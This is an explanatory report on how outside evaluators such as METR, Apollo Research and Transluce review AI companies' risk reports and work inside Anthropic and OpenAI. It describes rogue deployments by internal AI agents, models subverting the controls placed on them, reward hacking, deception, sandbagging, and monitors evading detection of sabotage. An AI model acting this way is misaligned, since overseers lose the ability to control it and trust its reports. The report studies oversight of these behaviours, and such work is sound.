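If an AI could do all the work of AI researchers, progress might become too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, because the model could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on Anthropic's tests that few were still hard enough to show this, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. The section takes up about five pages of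 the public report.

Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The supplement contained an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic followed up on the replies.

The questions were a large part of the problem. The most important one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they could have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had no grounds for calling the risk very low.

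METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main ways of deciding whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and it put the crucial question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had reason to doubt the replies even if the wording had been neutral, because its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

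Three of the 16 participants at first thought it likely that the model could replace a researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that employees might feel pressured to change their minds when Anthropic contacted only those who had given alarming answers. The summaries METR saw gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question and had been counted as a "no".

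The argument would have had a gap even if the survey had been perfect. Suppose AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research. This would not count as full automation, but AI might still improve much faster. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought the assumption was likely to be right but had not studied it.

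METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied solely on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a major scientific field in its months of public use. A reader who knew only that METR and Anthropic agreed would miss the more important finding, that Anthropic had not shown its conclusion to be true.

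### What Anthropic removed, and what it never put in

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the pilot report. The redacted material gave details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether anything removed affected a point on which the two disagreed. METR accepted all the redactions. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place, so readers could trust that nothing else was missing.

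Only two of the removed details affected METR's assessment: the estimated increase in computing power for Opus 4, and some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details secret but asked it to summarise them. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR the estimate, and added some information about how the two models differed. Readers could then see that this part of the argument relied on unpublished evidence that METR had read, but they could not tell whether anyone had verified it.

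Anthropic removed five passages from the report on Opus 4.6. It labelled four as intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had also indicated. Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for removing the fifth, and METR would have also cited the company's operational security. METR thought publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public much, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

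METR's approval of the redactions covers only a small part of what Anthropic kept private. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the answers it gave in correspondence, including those about the failed scan and the faulty experiment. The R&D section had no redactions for METR to review, but in it Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring results and a questionnaire that it had not published.

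### Why METR published two versions of its reviews

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic revised the report in response. METR then reviewed the revised version, which it received on 3 March, and dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The significant ones were that Anthropic had attributed misalignment too narrowly to one stage of training, and that it had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objections to the alignment tests and was still uncertain whether the model could hide misaligned goals.

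METR (2026) published two reviews, one of Anthropic's original report and one meant to match the corrected report that Anthropic was expected to publish. METR recommended the first because it assessed the original. Without it, readers would have had to guess how good Anthropic's reasoning was before an outsider corrected it. They need to know this because the company will write many more reports, some of which no outsider will review. But if METR had published only that review, readers would have found it criticising passages that Anthropic had since rewritten.

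METR did the same with the R&D section, where the two versions give noticeably different impressions. In the summary of its original review, METR reported a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence, the miscounted survey answer. In the summary of the updated review, METR reported no problems with the presentation because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. It explained the change in a footnote and an appendix, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

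Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement with METR let it check METR's reviews for confidential information before they were published. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review or the R&D review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of confidential material.

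### Checking an argument and making an independent assessment

In all three reviews, Anthropic decided which dangers to discuss and what evidence to offer, and METR criticised the result. METR distinguishes this from an assessment in which the outsider builds its own case for how dangerous or safe the models are. The company's list of dangers can limit what a reviewer looks for, but a reviewer can still notice omissions. For example, METR pointed out that part of the Opus 4.6 argument would be much weaker if another major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with poorer safeguards, and that Anthropic should have listed this as a condition.

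METR tried the second approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the companies' use of AI from 16 February to 16 March instead of waiting for one of them to release a model. METR had access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents, and the findings of an employee who had tested Anthropic's defences from the inside.

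METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive determined efforts to find it and shut it down. METR did not claim that a rogue deployment had happened.

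METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its unpublished information METR could use in public. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR had more freedom here than in the Anthropic reviews, where Anthropic could veto publication.

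The companies still had a good deal of influence. A company could leave the project without anyone announcing it, until it had approved any of its information for publication. The four named companies all stayed, but METR had to prepare its private reports knowing that an unhappy company might leave. Companies could also remove or anonymise anything about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main points were left out without a note.

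METR was open about its own compromises too. It depends on good relations with the companies, so it did not argue over every redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn something from the report about the four companies as a group, but not which one takes the most risk.

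### Biological weapons, and what a reader can find without access

METR did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, and said it lacked the expertise to compare those fields with AI research. SecureBio, the biology evaluator, has reported on one of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers' assessment of a later Anthropic model, cites SecureBio's report as an example of what a reviewer can do when a company shares all the unpublished data behind its decision and answers follow-up questions. A reviewer who must keep that data secret can still tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion.

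Redaction works differently in this field because the reviewer may know things that are too dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds such material on its own initiative. Before it publishes a report, it lets developers identify confidential business information, but they can't remove results for being unfavourable. It also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how much outsiders can learn without any access. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside researchers who used only what Anthropic had published agreed that this was probably right, but found that the evidence depended heavily on the opinions of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three had judged the model's usefulness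 for chemical weapons.

The researchers also questioned a test in which people and the model analysed and designed RNA sequences. They estimated that the people had received two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, whose allowance of text cost about $50. A larger allowance might have raised the model's score, so they asked Anthropic to publish how the score changed as the allowance grew. A reviewer with access, such as SecureBio, could have asked Anthropic to run the test again.

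Outsiders could have made many of METR's criticisms. Anyone who read Anthropic's reports and system card could see that the survey's sample of 16 employees was small and that five had changed their answers. They could also have argued that the model might recognise artificial tests, or that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. But they would not have known that the survey's lowest option was "below 50%", that one employee had never answered, or that Anthropic's first account of its training was mistaken.

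Some facts come out only when the company decides to disclose them. In its August report, Anthropic revealed that over eleven months it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off. Unlike a reader of the earlier reports, a reviewer could have asked whether the filters were running everywhere they should have been, but would have needed to think of the question and get an accurate answer.

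## On what terms do evaluators work inside the companies?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it had to send the company questions and could check few of the answers. An evaluator inside a company can look up many things directly, but only as far as its agreement with the company allows. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026 differ on almost every important term.

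### Levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access that companies, evaluators and regulators could all refer to. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

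| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including earlier versions and versions that do not refuse; read its written reasoning; switch off its filters | Broad topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, and how well its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
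| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data, and see the probability of each possible next word | Also the model's tools and settings, and how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also read and alter its internal activity | Also the detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, and the exact settings of the filters | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

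If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With AL2 access, the evaluator could read the probability of a short answer directly. They could also retrain the model, which can bring out an ability it normally refuses to use. At AL3, they could search the model's internal activity for signs that it is doing badly on purpose.

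Deeper access is also riskier for the company. Someone who can see a model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for companies. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's methods on a closed model.

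Evaluators often had far less time than even AL1 requires. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More documents would not have helped them much, because they had no time to use them.

The three levels apply to tests of what a model can do. They do not cover whether evaluators can question staff or publish their findings, which matters more when evaluators are judging how a company behaves. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by Charnock and seven co-authors, addresses those questions. It recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The first assessments would cover how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents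 to do, and whether its models are aligned.

### The promises of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them as a first step towards controlling the speed of AI development. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published later that month, describes the commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

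At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluations. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, said the signatories agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could allow such assessments without giving evaluators the same access as employees, so OpenAI could keep to the Accord and still break the promise Altman had made two weeks earlier.

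"Employee-level" is a loose term, since a company's accountants and its model trainers have access to different things. For the promise to be useful, the company would have to say which employees' access the evaluators will match.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea over the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since patched all the ones affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators have not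 verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The dispute over publication

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival.

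A follow-up Reuters story, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, explains why the two sides found it hard to agree. The information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, a company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, but they also determine whether people can trust a model's written reasoning, as METR found when it questioned Anthropic about its pilot report. An evaluator who had to leave out everything about training could publish a conclusion about whether that reasoning is trustworthy, but couldn't explain the basis for it.

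On 14 October METR proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly, and tell the public about redactions and limits on their access. METR had worked under weaker terms in its earlier reviews, two of which Anthropic could veto.

METR also proposed a method for assessing alignment from inside a company, by looking for the worst that the company's AI agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This access would include the training code and the simulated environments in which the company tests its models. METR also wanted to study past incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

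### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its programme the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Having these teams as a comparison makes the promise of employee-level access much easier to check. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

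METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Press accounts differ on whether METR can see material in those categories. NDTV describes it as off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the same categories as grounds for redaction. The difference hardly matters for customer data, but it matters more for architecture because some safety arguments depend on a model's design.

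METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR has similar publishing rights to evaluators in the middle tier but can see much more.

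SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable results gives less protection when the developer can refuse to approve the whole report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

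Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison is unfavourable to Anthropic, because large banks host whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in whatever they do not examine. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

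### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has a separate agreement with each of four organisations.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it lists four subjects, which OpenAI has turned into claims for Apollo to test:

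- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo had recommended this approach in September because a precise claim gives evaluators something they can disprove. A single attempted subversion would refute the third claim. But OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance which models and periods Apollo can examine, so Apollo could miss an attempt outside those periods.

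UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code and training data, and records of training runs showing how the model reasoned, where available, and which actions earned a reward. Apollo can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

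Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have access to a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents. It can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI will cover the cost of computing. The two also intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

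METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this review is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

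Goodfire, which develops tools for studying how models work internally, will use them to watch training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Charnock and colleagues had said that no outsider had yet tried similar access on a closed model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

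OpenAI calls the access "deep", a word that fits the information evaluators receive better than their use of the models. Apollo and Transluce can read the models' unedited reasoning, and Apollo can query unfinished versions. Charnock and colleagues class both kinds of access as AL1. Access to training run records and safety case documents is more unusual, because few outsiders have been able to compare a company's internal evidence with its public claims.

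### The terms compared

The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic to the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are public in most detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting control | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up intended |
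| Evaluators | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Systems | Roughly those open to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Relevant code, data and training records, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| People | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
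| Right to publish | Without prior approval | Two reports with its own conclusions | One report, with no results on models used only internally |
| Grounds for redaction | Customer data, privileged information, some details of architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to contest a redaction | Can dispute it publicly | Can explain how it affects the conclusions | Can appeal within OpenAI, and say publicly if it affected the conclusions |

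OpenAI's grounds for redaction are much broader than Anthropic's. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove nearly all of its new evidence. Transluce could still publish its conclusions and tell readers if the redactions had weakened them. Readers would then know how far to trust the report but could not check it themselves.

Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, it would send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body drawn from the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Both can overrule the staff Transluce works with, but all their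 members belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

Even narrow grounds for redaction may leave readers with little to check. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence on this subject is commercially sensitive. The report still led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

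### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. As a party to one of the agreements, it had no obvious reason to understate that access.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She thought these conversations were important because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms.

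Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners and would let them do useful work. His main criticism was that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will look mainly at how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work. Transluce may learn next year how test results affect releases, but nobody is currently assigned to find out, for example, whether the executives who can veto a training run ever do so. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, covers the company's practices as well as its models.

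Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hoped he was wrong.

OpenAI said in its announcement that assessors would have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said these included some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to "deepen these relationships over time". She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

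OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting with a narrow scope. Krell's criticism of Anthropic's programme suggests that six people testing four precise claims may learn more in four months than six people who are free to read anything. But a narrow scope does not explain why OpenAI must choose which employees the investigators can talk to. Altman had promised employee-like access, and these agreements do not provide it.

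### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish information learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitor's records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

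Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a careful evaluator would look for confirmation anyway. But this rule lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a claim that might embarrass it. When Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI also learns that somebody has talked, and if only a few approved employees know about the monitor, OpenAI may be able to guess who.

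An employee who is not on the approved list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), any follow-up on confidential information must also go through OpenAI. Staff with the most serious concerns may be the least willing to raise them this way. METR had proposed private interviews, which would avoid part of this problem.

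OpenAI's recent dismissals give staff another reason to be careful. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. OpenAI has since dismissed three of its own safety researchers who were closely involved with the resulting report. Mowshowitz describes the stated reason as some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

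All three researchers have criticised the new agreements, saying the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni said that he asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and that nobody had a good answer.

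OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, and most companies would probably fire an employee who passed on trade secrets without permission. It would be much more worrying if the three had told reviewers only what the reviewers needed to understand the attack. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what OpenAI had told them they could share.

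In either case, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking freely. Someone who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say less, and the evaluator may never find out what they left out. Mowshowitz also expects this effect. California's protection for safety staff who go to the attorney general does not obviously cover an employee who mentions a smaller doubt to a private evaluator. Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR helps, but it is not a guarantee against punishment. Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by writing down what any employee may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first.

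## Who is qualified and independent enough to judge?

Even with full access, evaluators need to know what to look for and be free to report what they find. Few people have the knowledge, and many of them have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or rely on one for access to its models.

### Which experts a plan needs

No single profession can judge a whole plan. Consider again the company whose newest model writes its software while an older model watches for sabotage. Specialists from four fields would examine different parts of that plan:

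- A machine learning researcher would ask whether the 300 invented sabotage attempts resemble anything the new model would really do.
- A safety engineer would want to see the whole system, including the staff who read the alerts, and would ask what happens if two precautions fail on the same day.
- A security specialist would attack the monitor, or look for a way to get code to customers without passing through it.
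- An alignment theorist would ask whether the argument still holds once the new model can work out how the older one judges it.

A company could hire all four and still leave a risk unchecked. An ordinary security firm might check that thieves cannot copy the monitor, and an AI specialist might check that it detects sabotage, while neither checks whether someone could corrupt its training data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

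### How far the experts disagree

Qualified people disagree about how to achieve alignment and even about whether it is a serious subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed it as "very fringe" until quite recently. A panel of eminent professors chosen ten years ago might have rejected the subject without looking closely at any plan.

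Alignment researchers also disagree among themselves. Some think training with human feedback, the first step in OpenAI's 2022 plan, is real progress, while others think it does little to align systems more capable than people. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were similarly divided over MIRI's mathematics.

Experts also differ on how much tests reveal. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen was describing today's models and Selsam a trend, but evidence like Mallen's will become less convincing if that trend continues.

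People disagree about whether a company needs a detailed plan. In an online discussion, a critic told Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's long 2025 paper, that a large and important project should have a roadmap detailed enough for people to check. The critic offered odds of 10 to 1 that projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had one early on. Shah replied that the critic's view matched his experience of projects taking up to about ten person-years, but not of large ones.

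These are individual examples, so they show that the disagreements are deep but not how many experts hold each view.

### What a review can settle anyway

Shah and his critic argued partly over what counts as a plan. The critic said that a roadmap could simply be a list of the core technical problems with some plausible solutions to try. Shah answered that DeepMind's paper already contained one by this standard. They still disagreed about whether the paper dealt with superintelligence, but a reviewer who had asked for a definition of "plan" at the start would have prevented some of the argument.

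Reviewers can also find invalid steps without agreeing about the future of AI. Suppose the company in the example argues that because its monitor caught 98% of the sabotage attempts its staff invented, it will catch 98% of the new model's own attempts. This follows only if the two kinds of attempt are equally hard to detect. An optimist and a pessimist can agree that the company has left out this assumption, even if they disagree about whether it is true.

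People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still agree that a piece of evidence does not support a claim. Whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%, they can accept METR's point that a survey whose most sceptical answer was "below 50%" could not show that a risk was very low.

Reviewers cannot determine whether a method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones, because nobody has those models to test. They could help readers by separating faults that anyone should acknowledge from objections that depend on the reviewers' own expectations about AI.

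### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A company usually chooses its own evaluators. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can often also approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI has a security reason to vet people who will see its code, but the same power would let it reject a researcher known for harsh reports.

Evaluators have little power to refuse poor terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

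Funding is another difficulty. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will pay evaluators, and says they need a viable business model. Most evaluators are non-profits, and the field relies on donations and payments from AI companies.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but the companies give it access to unreleased models and some free computing power. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators may soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model, even if nobody asks them to. Donations can create a bias too, since an evaluator whose donors believed AI was extremely dangerous might hesitate to report that a model was safe.

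OpenAI denies discouraging scrutiny. It told CNBC that it had dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The company said working closely with independent safety organisations would remain a core part of its safety work.

### Goodfire and other ties

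Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has the clearest commercial conflict of interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations over the summer between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including Altman. At the time, OpenAI was trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches.

IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives more of that report. A senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership. Investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion in February. The two sides did not agree on a sale, because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

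Goodfire's refusal of OpenAI's offer is some evidence that OpenAI does not control it. But Goodfire still has two financial reasons to please OpenAI, which could make another offer and is the kind of customer Goodfire's business depends on. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, but that is a small sum for a company of Goodfire's value and probably matters less than the prospect of selling to OpenAI. These ties do not make Goodfire's technical work unreliable, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who have good reason to want accurate results. However, the public should treat Goodfire's published findings as a supplier's account.

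Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models, but Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest. Accenture referred NPR to those press releases, and Anthropic did not reply.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at DeepMind and, for three years, at OpenAI. She said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she left partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop safety tests, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A former employee may therefore be a better informed and harsher judge than a stranger. METR has also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people working on one of its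 evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a policy for weighing the skills it needs against possible bias.

Researchers often move between AI developers and the outside organisations that might review them. Goodfire employs Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher whose work particularly interested Altman during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, and Paul Christiano founded the research centre that METR grew out of. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. He is probably right,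 but that is a reason to disclose such ties in detail and to include someone without them on each review team.

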